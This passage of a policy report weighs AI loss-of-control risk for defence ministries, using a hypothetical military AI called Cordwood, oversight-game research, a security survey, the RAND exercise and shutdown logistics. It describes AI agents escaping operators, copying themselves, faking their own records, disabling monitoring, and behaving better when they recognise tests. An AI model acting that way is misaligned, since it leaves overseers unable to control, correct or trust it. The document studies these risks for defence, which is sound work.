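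The software that interprets the signals is a weak point too. If it misreads hesitation as approval, the record will show that the officer agreed. An AI agent able to alter that software could approve its own proposals in her name. OpenAI's agents experimented with faking entries in their own records during the Hugging Face incident, so a ministry would have good reason to keep the interface and its logs on equipment that no agent can change.

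Soldiers with implants also need protection from their own military. They cannot refuse lawful orders as easily as civilian patients can refuse treatment, and a military that controls the implants could monitor their attention or discourage dissent. Human judgement also cannot act as a check on an AI if the military or the AI can alter that judgement. In December 2020 the French defence ministry's ethics committee approved research on enhancing soldiers but opposed changes that would take away their free will.

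### What embryo selection could achieve

For a defence ministry, enhancing people is a very different bioengineering project from engineering other living things, such as microbes that make fuel or detect explosives.

Embryo selection is the best-studied proposal for raising human intelligence with genetics. A fertility clinic may produce several embryos for a couple. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants, most of which matter very little individually. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest predicted score.

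In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated how much selecting embryos might raise IQ, which averages 100. They assumed that the predictable differences in IQ among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from choosing it is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

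Newer genetic studies suggest a smaller effect. Some variants seem to predict intelligence only because they are more common in families that also give their children other advantages. Comparing siblings removes much of that distortion, since they usually grow up in the same home. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used data from 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points. The more recent *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6, even with the best predictor this method could provide.

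A gain of 6 points implies a spread of about 3.9 points, roughly half what Shulman and Bostrom assumed. The table applies both spreads to different numbers of embryos.

| Best embryo out of | Gain with a spread of 7.5 | Gain with a spread of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 12.6 points |

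By the newer estimate, increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 100 adds less than 4 points. Most couples would struggle to produce even 10 healthy embryos, and the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth.

A small average gain could still matter to a ministry looking for exceptional people. About 13 in every 10,000 children have an IQ above 145. If embryo selection raised the average by 6 points without changing the spread of scores, that number would rise to about 47. A gain of 11.5 points would raise it to about 128. But the ministry would need 10,000 willing families and some 100,000 embryos to get a few dozen more such people, some of whom might choose other careers. It could probably recruit more talent by paying its existing specialists better.

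Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. A child from a programme that began in 2027 could not join an army until about 2046, or finish a research degree until the mid-2050s. For much of that time, the ministry would not know how well its choice had worked.

Iterated embryo selection, a more ambitious idea, would remove some of the delay. Researchers would take cells from a selected embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, and use these to make the next set of embryos. They could repeat this several times before anyone carried a pregnancy. In theory, this could raise a trait by several standard deviations within a fraction of a human generation, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Iterated embryo selection*. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might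 raise IQ by up to 65 points, with diminishing returns.

That estimate is much less certain than the figure for one round. Scientists have produced mice from laboratory-made eggs, but they have not reliably made human eggs this way. Nobody knows whether genetic predictions would remain valid for combinations of variants that no living person has, or what else those combinations would change. The last embryo would also take years to grow into an adult.

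### Military interest in altered people

Armed forces already use modest biological enhancement. The US Air Force has given pilots amphetamines to keep them awake on long missions. In 2002 an American pilot who had taken them killed four Canadian soldiers when he bombed a training exercise in Afghanistan. His lawyers said the pills might have impaired his judgement, but the official investigation blamed him. Even a familiar drug can therefore raise doubts about who is responsible for a decision.

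*Human Augmentation*, a 2021 report by British and German military planners, covers drugs, genetic engineering, exoskeletons and brain interfaces. The planners recommended thinking of "the person as a platform", to be upgraded like a ship or aircraft. They considered genetic changes and invasive interfaces less mature than wearable equipment. The report was an early study of possibilities, and it did not lead either government to adopt a programme to breed or engineer soldiers.

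American concern focuses on China. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, asked for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years and warned that China was close to dominating the field. It raised the prospect of genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers, but most of its proposals concerned factories, medicines, data and supply chains. In 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, claimed that China had tested ways of enhancing its troops, but he published no evidence. There is good evidence of military interest in biotechnology, but not of a programme to create more intelligent soldiers.

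### Organisms that copy themselves

An engineered organism could escape its makers' control without being intelligent. Zebrafish that scientists had engineered to glow escaped from fish farms in Brazil into streams in the Atlantic Forest, and biologists reported in 2022 that the fish were breeding there. They have caused no known disaster, but ordering a recall or closing the farms would not remove them.

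A natural virus gives a better idea of the possible speed. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a virus on an island as a way to control wild rabbits. It reached the mainland before they had decided to release it and killed millions of rabbits within months. The programme's managers had a quarantine and full authority to stop the trial, but neither could stop the virus once it was spreading among wild animals.

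The runaway copies of Cordwood need computers, electricity and network connections that people can cut off, whereas an organism may need only a suitable habitat. But Cordwood, unlike an organism, could recognise an attempt to stop it and plan a response. Mutation and natural selection can still gradually undo the limits that an organism's designers built in.

### How the technologies compare

The same five questions give very different answers for an implant, a selected child and a released organism.

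| | Brain implant | Embryo selection | Released organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace compared with checking | Trials take years, but software updates can take days | About 20 years before adult results | Can spread before anyone identifies it |
| Copying | One operation per person | One pregnancy per child | Reproduces by itself |
| Reversal | Users can often switch it off, though removal needs surgery | Impossible in a living person, and children may inherit the changes | Difficult or impossible once it is common |
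| Noticing faults | Small trials catch common faults | Some effects appear only in adulthood | Contained tests may miss how it behaves in the wild |
| Who can halt it | User, doctor, company or regulator | Parents, clinic or regulator before pregnancy | Nobody by order; an eradication campaign might |

An implant is harder to switch off once its user depends on it. Second Sight, an American company, fitted about 350 people with implants that restored limited vision, then stopped supporting the technology around 2020 when it ran short of money. Some recipients later lost that vision when their devices failed and they could not get repairs. A military force whose pilots needed implants to fly their aircraft would face the same problem if its supplier stopped supporting them.

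Rivals could monitor these programmes more easily than an AI project in one respect, because large numbers of hospitals, patients and surgeons are hard to hide. They would find it harder to tell whether a programme's purpose was medical or military. An implant that lets a paralysed man control a robotic arm could also let a soldier control a drone, and the surgery would look the same.

Enhanced people also pose a different political danger from a disobedient machine. One of Vinge's reviewers told him that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge feared that humanity's long history of deadly competition would influence how such people behaved. They would have their own interests and could refuse orders for good or bad reasons, but they would also have rights, and a government could not morally switch them off or delete them. If they used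 their abilities to take power, it would be a human seizure of power, like the one by the six Cordwood conspirators.

### Where AI could speed up the slower routes

Brain interfaces already use AI, because their software has to learn what each pattern of signals means. A software update can improve an implant without another operation. An update can also reach every user at once, so a faulty one could affect a whole squadron on the same day. China's regulator approved a standard in September 2026 for devices that use AI to process electrical signals from the brain, covering how companies collect, label and store the data. It takes effect in September 2027, according to Du and Li (2026) in *China releases world’s first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard*.

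Surgery may also become faster. In December 2025 Musk said that Neuralink would start high-volume production and almost entirely automate the surgery in 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Elon Musk*. So far, published participant numbers have risen only from 21 to just over 30 between January and November, or about one a month. Even at a hundred times that rate, Neuralink would reach only about 1,000 people a year.

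AI can help biologists analyse genetic data and choose which experiments to run. It might shorten the work of making human eggs in a laboratory or designing a useful microbe. But children would still take just as long to grow up, and researchers would still have to wait to see whether an implant caused harm after ten years. These delays will keep human enhancement slow as long as governments insist on seeing results before expanding a programme.

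A government afraid of losing an AI race might not insist on long-term safety evidence. It could fit implants to thousands of troops after a short trial, or allow iterated selection before anyone knew how the first children had fared. Engineered organisms have no comparable delay after release, so faster design could leave regulators with very little time. The pace could also increase through the feedback Bostrom described, in which AI helps enhance researchers who then build better AI. But those researchers would take decades to grow up or years to receive implants, so AI would probably have changed a great deal before they could contribute.

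## How the risk is estimated

A minister who wants to know how likely Cordwood's successor is to escape cannot calculate it from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because there are no failed AGI programmes to count. Researchers have instead tried to assess the risk with calculations, experiments on today's models, surveys, scenarios, lists of warning signs and formal tests. Only some of these methods produce a probability, and those probabilities differ enormously.

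### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The Manhattan Project's physicists had no past cases from which to estimate the risk either. Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. He took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

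The physicists compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation, because the fire could spread only if the gains were larger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, who concluded that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", whatever the temperature. At extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but reaching those temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, an effect called Compton scattering would remove more energy and make a chain reaction impossible.

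In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this figure.

Compton's figure is doubtful. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the wartime analysis, nor anything from which a reader could derive one. The analysis compares energy gains with energy losses. It did acknowledge a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and it called for further work. In 2000 Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably stated the figure, because Compton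 apparently never corrected Buck. If so, it is evidence of how much risk one wartime leader would accept, but not of how large the risk actually was.

With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent uses the same arithmetic to criticise physicists who called a particle collider safe. He argues that matching the usual standards for radiation hazards would require a catastrophe risk no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations are not counted. No AI developer could show that it met this standard.

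A calculation can also contain an error that the people making it don't notice. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites John Downer and M. V. Ramana's argument that experts usually underestimate the risk of catastrophic nuclear reactor accidents, because reactors tend to fail for reasons nobody anticipated. Some claimed failure rates are as low as one per million years of operation. The world's reactors had run for about 15,000 years in total, so at that rate the chance of at least one such failure would have been about 1.5 percent. Catastrophic accidents nevertheless happened at both Chernobyl and Fukushima, although neither plant had the safety systems of the newest designs.

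Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation has a serious flaw and the true risk is one in a hundred. The possible flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or ten in a million, so the total risk is about 11 in a million, almost all of it from doubt about the calculation. That doubt would be much larger for AGI, because engineers have no equation that compares an AI's ability to escape with its operators' ability to stop it.

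### A Compton constant for AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), from the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nevertheless propose measuring something similar. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they call the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the "Compton constant". The paper puts Compton's own figure at 30 in a million, ten times the one in Buck's interview. The word "constant" is misleading, since the probability would depend on the system, its safeguards and how its owners used it.

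The group's method starts with contests in which a stronger AI model tries to get past a weaker one acting as a guard. In one game, the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the guard inspects the code. In another, an AI spends five simulated months trying to escape from a company while a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model narrates and decides who won. The researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess and fitted lines showing how skill at each game changes with general ability.

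They then modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every link has to hold, so the researchers multiplied together the guards' chances of winning at each link. If three links each held 90 percent of the time, for example, the whole chain would hold about 73 percent of the time.

They estimated the results for a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about ten points in eleven games. Even with the best number of links, oversight succeeded only 9.4 percent of the time in the escape game and 10 percent in the hidden-flaw game. It succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debating game, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

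The percentages that Engels and colleagues report describe the games, and the researchers do not claim that a real superintelligence would escape 90 percent of the time. The models acted out an escape because the researchers had told them to, and the code flaws were often obvious to people. The calculation also treats the links as independent, although a fault that fools one supervisor may fool the next. For now, the work offers a way to organise better experiments.

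The paper also shows how a small risk accumulates when people take it repeatedly. If each attempt to supervise a new system has probability p of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one attempt a year, that chance falls below half within seven years if the risk per attempt is 10 percent, and in about 69 years if it is 1 percent. A government that expects to replace its most capable system every year should therefore estimate the risk across the whole series of systems, not just for the next one.

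Experts' guesses do not narrow the range much. According to the paper, Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible, Dario Amodei estimates it at 10 to 20 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton considers loss of control the default outcome.

### What 111 national security professionals expect

The best evidence of what American security officials think comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and National Security Council staff. The foreword, by the think tank's chief executive and the former Maven chief Jack Shanahan, describes an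 attempt to find "a Compton Constant of our own".

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It offered $150 to those who finished. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. Tegmark co-founded this non-profit, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. The think tank says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. Because of the non-profit's support, the survey is not a fully independent check on the concerns of Tegmark's group, though the answers may still be valid.

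These are the main results on timing and loss of control.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems appear? | Median 2032; 63% expect them by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will they give way to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 people answered never |
| Will there be reliable warning signs before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
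| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% chose a probability of at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority chose less than 1% |
| What risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% chose less than 1%, 26% chose 5% or more, 24% were too uncertain |

The 33 percent figure is easy to misread because the published wording does not specify how many systems would be outside human control, for how long, or whether people could recover them. Of those who answered, 87 percent put the probability of losing control at 10 percent or higher, but only 26 percent gave a catastrophe that high a probability, even though the catastrophe question covered a longer period. Many respondents must therefore have had in mind a loss of control that would not kill millions. If the question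 covers incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, the right answer was already 100 percent, though OpenAI disclosed that attack only after the survey closed.

Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", according to Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. A median of 33 percent does not support that description.

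The executive summary reports that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest risk they would accept. But only 56 people gave concrete answers for both the risk and their limit, so this represents about 34 people, or 31 percent of the sample. Of the 56, 45 percent chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. Another 16 percent chose the same range for both, so their estimates may have been slightly above or below their limits. The remaining 39 percent put the risk below their limit. Fewer than half therefore clearly considered the risk too high, though that is still about 25 experienced people.

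In written comments, some respondents worried less about a sudden failure than about gradual loss of control. They also saw no framework for acting on a warning sign. A vocal minority argued that AGI and superintelligence are not useful concepts for policy, partly because companies can define the terms to attract investment. Others expected a breakthrough to AGI, followed quickly by superintelligence.

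Respondents disagreed widely about the probability of disaster but largely agreed on which limits to propose. Ninety-six percent said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said AI should not autonomously control the systems that command and communicate with nuclear forces. These answers are preferences, so they can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to escape human control.

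Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative and probably includes too many people who already consider AI an important issue. All respondents were based in the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the early ones, and 16 people answered in interviews, where they may have wanted to appear responsible. Views may also have shifted as new models came out during the survey.

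The low response rate could greatly affect the survey's results. If all 239 invited people who did not complete the survey had put the chance of AI outside human control below 10 percent, the share at 10 percent or higher would fall from 87 percent to about 28 percent. This assumption is extreme, but the views of those 239 people are unknown.

Respondents were also experts in security, not in forecasting. The researchers asked each of them for three dates: an early one with a 10 percent chance that the event would have happened by then, a middle one, and a late one with a 90 percent chance. Nineteen of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order. Two had reversed them, and the other 17 had made a less obvious mistake. This is a reason to treat the medians as a summary of professional opinion rather than a measurement of the risk.

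### Scenarios and warning signs

Some researchers describe possible outcomes without estimating their probabilities. A 2025 RAND study outlined eight scenarios for AGI development, which differ in how widely control of the technology spreads and who gains from it. They range from a world led by the United States and its allies to one in which AI itself takes power. The researchers started with assumptions about technology and politics and developed scenarios that fit them.

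Scenarios help a ministry notice choices it has not prepared for. The Cordwood programme, for example, might have plans for a Chinese breakthrough but none for a system that its operators cannot stop. RAND has also run exercises in which participants respond to an AI emergency. But eight scenarios do not each have a one-in-eight chance of happening, and adding three more about war would not make war more likely.

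Detail can also distort estimates by making a scenario easier to believe while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although its scenario included the first group's event and so could not be more likely. Vivid details in an account of an AI escaping from a military data centre can have the same effect.

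Warning signs are meant to show whether the world is moving towards a dangerous scenario. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among about 80 officials, researchers and company representatives at the US Capitol in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute also funded this work. Participants thought academic benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic danger and preferred to watch for AI that could automate much of research and development, operate alone for long periods, or shape military and strategic decisions.

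These signs are more relevant to a defence ministry than test scores are, but they are vague. Maven and Claude ranked targets before the war with Iran, and OpenAI's agents worked unsupervised for days. Two of the three signs may therefore have already appeared, depending on what counts as "shaping" a decision and how long is "long".

A warning sign is informative only if it appears more often in dangerous programmes than in safe ones. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Cordwood is dangerously misaligned, then learns that it can work alone for a week, which is true of 90 percent of dangerous systems and 60 percent of safe ones. Of 100 such programmes, nine would be dangerous and show the sign, and 54 would be safe and show it. The risk rises only to 9 in 63, or about 14 percent. If she instead learns that Cordwood has disabled its own monitoring, which 90 percent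 of dangerous systems but only 10 percent of safe ones do, the risk rises to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why signs of misbehaviour can matter more than signs of capability, which any successful programme will display.

However, misbehaviour may come too late to be a useful warning. Survey respondents were evenly split over whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI, which suggests that a ministry should not plan to wait for one. The Federation of American Scientists reports broad agreement that, because the timing is uncertain, preparation should start early with what participants called "no-regrets" measures, which would be worthwhile whether AGI came soon or late.

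### What Pentagon tests could measure

Formal testing produces more direct evidence. Congress ordered a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI in section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). A team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must write a framework by 1 June 2027 that covers performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security, and that matches the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use. The Pentagon must then use it to assess its major AI systems.

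Testers will use this process to judge whether a model is good enough for its intended use. The section does not mention loss of control or require an estimate of its probability. It also exempts systems still in research or testing, so an AGI programme could go through its most dangerous stage of development without an assessment.

Even thorough testing could not easily establish that the risk is very low. If a system passes all of N independent tests, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at roughly 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. If Cordwood passed a hundred tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Lowering the limit to Compton's three in a million would take a million tests without a failure, and a single failure would raise the limit above that figure.

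The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real operations and that the system behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic found in Mythos 5, undermines the second assumption. If Cordwood recognises tests and behaves better in them, a million clean results show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

### Multiplying the steps

When nobody can measure the whole risk, an analyst can divide it into steps and estimate each one. The following numbers for Cordwood's successor are invented.

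- There is a 0.5 chance that the ministry builds a system able to escape its operators.
- If it does, there is a 0.3 chance that training leaves the system with a tendency to try.
- If so, there is a 0.4 chance that the tests miss the fault.
- If they do, there is a 0.5 chance that the operators fail to stop the system in time.

Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percent. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving every number gives 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.2 percent. Doubling every number gives 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 1, or 48 percent. Differing from the original by a factor of two at every step is a modest disagreement on questions like these, but two analysts who did so, one halving and the other doubling, would get risks about 250 times apart.

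Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the correct risk only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. People often estimate each step separately, which gives the wrong result when the steps are correlated. A ministry's race with a rival, for example, may lead it to train its system less carefully, shorten its tests and hire too few operators.

| Step | Rushed | Careful | Average |
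|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry builds a system able to escape | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The system tends to try | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The tests miss the fault | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The operators fail to stop it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All four multiplied | 22.4% | 0.04% | 3% |

The true risk is 11.2 percent, the average of the two products, 22.4 percent and 0.04 percent. An analyst who multiplies the averages, which are the same as in the first example, still gets 3 percent. The true risk is almost four times as high because the failures cluster in the rushed programme. If the ministry has built a system able to escape, the programme was probably rushed, so the chance that the system tends to try is 0.42 instead of 0.3, and the later probabilities rise even more.

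Factors can also move in opposite directions. A ministry might test its most capable systems most carefully, or a frightening failure in training might lead it to double the number of operators. Multiplying the averages would then overstate the risk.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. An analyst who splits the story into ten steps and gives each a probability of 70 percent gets a total below 3 percent, even though every step seems likely. Adding detail is therefore an easy way to produce a low number. An analyst can also easily leave out other routes to the same outcome. The Cordwood chain covers only a system that escapes. If loss of control over the programme and gradual loss of control each had an independent 3 percent chance, the chance of at least one of the three would be nearly 9 percent.

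The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known estimate of this kind in 2021. He multiplied six probabilities, ranging from 40 to 95 percent, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The main benefit of giving a probability for each step is that critics can see which step they disagree with.

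### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on these forecasts. People can estimate a risk from past cases, as insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe and no well-tested theory of it, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that AI researchers, or anyone else, have special knowledge that makes their judgement reliable.

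It is hard to check who is good at estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Election forecasters can be judged on many past results, but estimates of 1 percent and 0.01 percent for an AI catastrophe will both appear right every year until one happens. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

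This objection is a persuasive reason not to treat 3 percent, or the survey's 33 percent, as a fact about the world. The usual reply is that a government has to decide anyway, and its decision implies an estimate even if nobody writes one down. Suppose the minister believes that losing control would be 99 times as bad as success would be good. Going ahead then makes sense only if the risk is below 1 percent, so if she goes ahead, she is acting as if it is, whether or not she has thought about it.

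The reply shows that some estimate is unavoidable, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. The three versions of the Cordwood chain gave 0.2, 3 and 48 percent, which fall on both sides of the minister's limit. An analyst who reported only the middle figure would hide what the minister most needs to know, which is that the evidence does not settle her decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. This is close to the "no-regrets" approach, and it works well for measures that require little sacrifice, such as better incident reporting. It also suits a rule that keeps nuclear decisions in human hands, which 96 percent of the survey's respondents could support without agreeing on any forecast. It is less helpful when a policy requires a large sacrifice. With a six-month pause, for example, the ministry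 might lose its lead over a rival, so it would regret the pause if the risk was small.

For a choice like that, the probabilities of the separate steps may be more useful than their product. If the minister thinks tests would miss a dangerous fault 70 percent of the time and the director thinks 10 percent, auditors could plant 20 faults in copies of Cordwood and count how many the testers catch. If the testers missed eight, that would be some evidence for the 0.4 in the chain, at least for the kinds of fault that auditors know how to plant.

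## How a programme or a system could be stopped

A minister who decides that the risk is too high might want to shut down a running system, halt the programme building its successor, or make a rival government halt its own programme. Shutting down a system is mostly a technical job, and there may be only hours to do it. Halting a programme requires legal authority over its staff, money and contracts, and getting a rival to halt its programme requires threats or an agreement.

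### From the first alarm to recovery

When some copies of Cordwood keep probing foreign networks after the colonel orders them to stop, his staff must first notice the traffic. They must then work out whether Cordwood is disobeying, an enemy has hijacked it, or one of their own officers gave it a secret order. Each case needs a different remedy, since locking out an officer would not stop a disobedient machine.

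The colonel has the authority to switch off the ministry's own computers, but the rented servers belong to a company, perhaps a foreign one, which may want a formal request before it cuts off a customer. If the engineers start by cutting the power, they may erase the records in the computers' memory that show where the other copies went. Disconnecting the data centre from outside networks first would contain the local copies and preserve that evidence.

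Recovery takes longer. The engineers have to restore files from before the fault began and change every password that Cordwood could have learned. Meanwhile, people have to defend the ministry's networks without it.

### RAND's exercise

RAND has examined how American officials might handle a much larger emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants across the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience.

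The participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the incident. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI had acted by itself, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it, and they might start a war if they wrongly blamed China for an accident.

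They did find some measures that would help no matter who was to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal their motives. All four groups wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many participants doubted that existing capabilities would be enough, and thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

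The participants lacked basics such as a list of the most vulnerable machines and a reliable way to shut down selected ones. Foreign companies had made many of the robots, so those companies would have to cooperate. Some participants wanted physical off switches that an AI could not override, but others worried about how these would affect security and civil rights. The government also needed experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, most of whom work for private companies. Participants in one group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the communications network needed to coordinate any of this.

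They also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials would want in such a crisis, but not of how likely one is, because the designers wrote the escape and the spread into the story. It also did not test whether the government could identify the culprit, because the organisers told participants who it was. A week may be optimistic, because OpenAI's agents were active for 11 days in July 2026 before a security alert led the company to them. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which participants might have better tools for attribution, which could show whether those tools change the outcome.

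### Why shutdown gets harder after copies spread

When an AI runs in one data centre, the operators know which machines it uses and control their power and network connections. Once copies have spread, someone has to find every one of them, because a single surviving copy that can replicate could start the problem again. If there are 1,000 copies and a search has a 99 percent chance of finding any given one, it will miss ten on average. To have an even chance of finding them all, the searchers would need a 99.93 percent chance of finding each one, assuming that each search succeeds or fails independently.

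Efforts to stop Conficker, a malicious program that appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers, partly succeeded. Security companies and internet registries blocked most of the addresses from which it could receive new instructions, which largely cut it off from the people who had written it. But it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years later.

A very capable AI would be harder to outwit than a weaker one, but it might be easier to find, because the largest models need specialised chips and a fairly small number of companies own most of them. Those companies could look for unexplained activity on their chips and cut it off. The AI would be harder to find and cut off if engineers, or the AI itself, made a smaller version that ran well on ordinary computers.

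A wide shutdown also causes damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours. Officials who expect that kind of disruption may delay an order to disconnect until they are certain it is necessary, which would give the AI more time to spread.

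Better backups and trained staff would make them less reluctant. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that governments should expect serious AI accidents and prepare to recover from them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly.

### Who could order a military programme to stop

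In the United States, the president or the defence secretary could order the Pentagon to halt an AGI programme. Officials below them could stop parts of it. For example, many federal contracts let a contracting officer suspend work for up to 90 days, or longer if the company agrees. A six-month pause would therefore require either the companies' consent or ending the contracts. A 1974 law also requires the president to notify Congress if he withholds funds it has approved, so he could not simply keep the programme's unspent money.

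Congress could ban the programme or refuse to pay for it, but a ban needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. That makes Congress too slow for an emergency. A court could block a programme that broke the law, but judges usually defer to the government on military matters, and someone with the right to sue would first have to know about it. In China, Xi Jinping could order a programme stopped himself, because he chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

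An order to stop a project also has to cover the work, not just the project's name. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism, but a classified section of the law let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the project had moved to the National Security Agency under new names. Congress had permitted some of this, so it had not lost control of the programme, but few people outside the government could have known how much of the work had stopped.

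### What a stopping rule would have to specify

Officials could agree in advance on what would make them stop. This would help with one of the Cordwood minister's difficulties, since her colleagues could vote on a rule before there were any test results too secret for them to read.

The rule would need a measurable trigger, because "stop if the system becomes dangerous" would leave people to argue later about whether it had. The minister could use the auditors' test with 20 planted faults and halt training if the testers miss more than four. She would also have to say who runs the test, because a director whose schedule depends on the result has a reason to plant faults that are easy to find.

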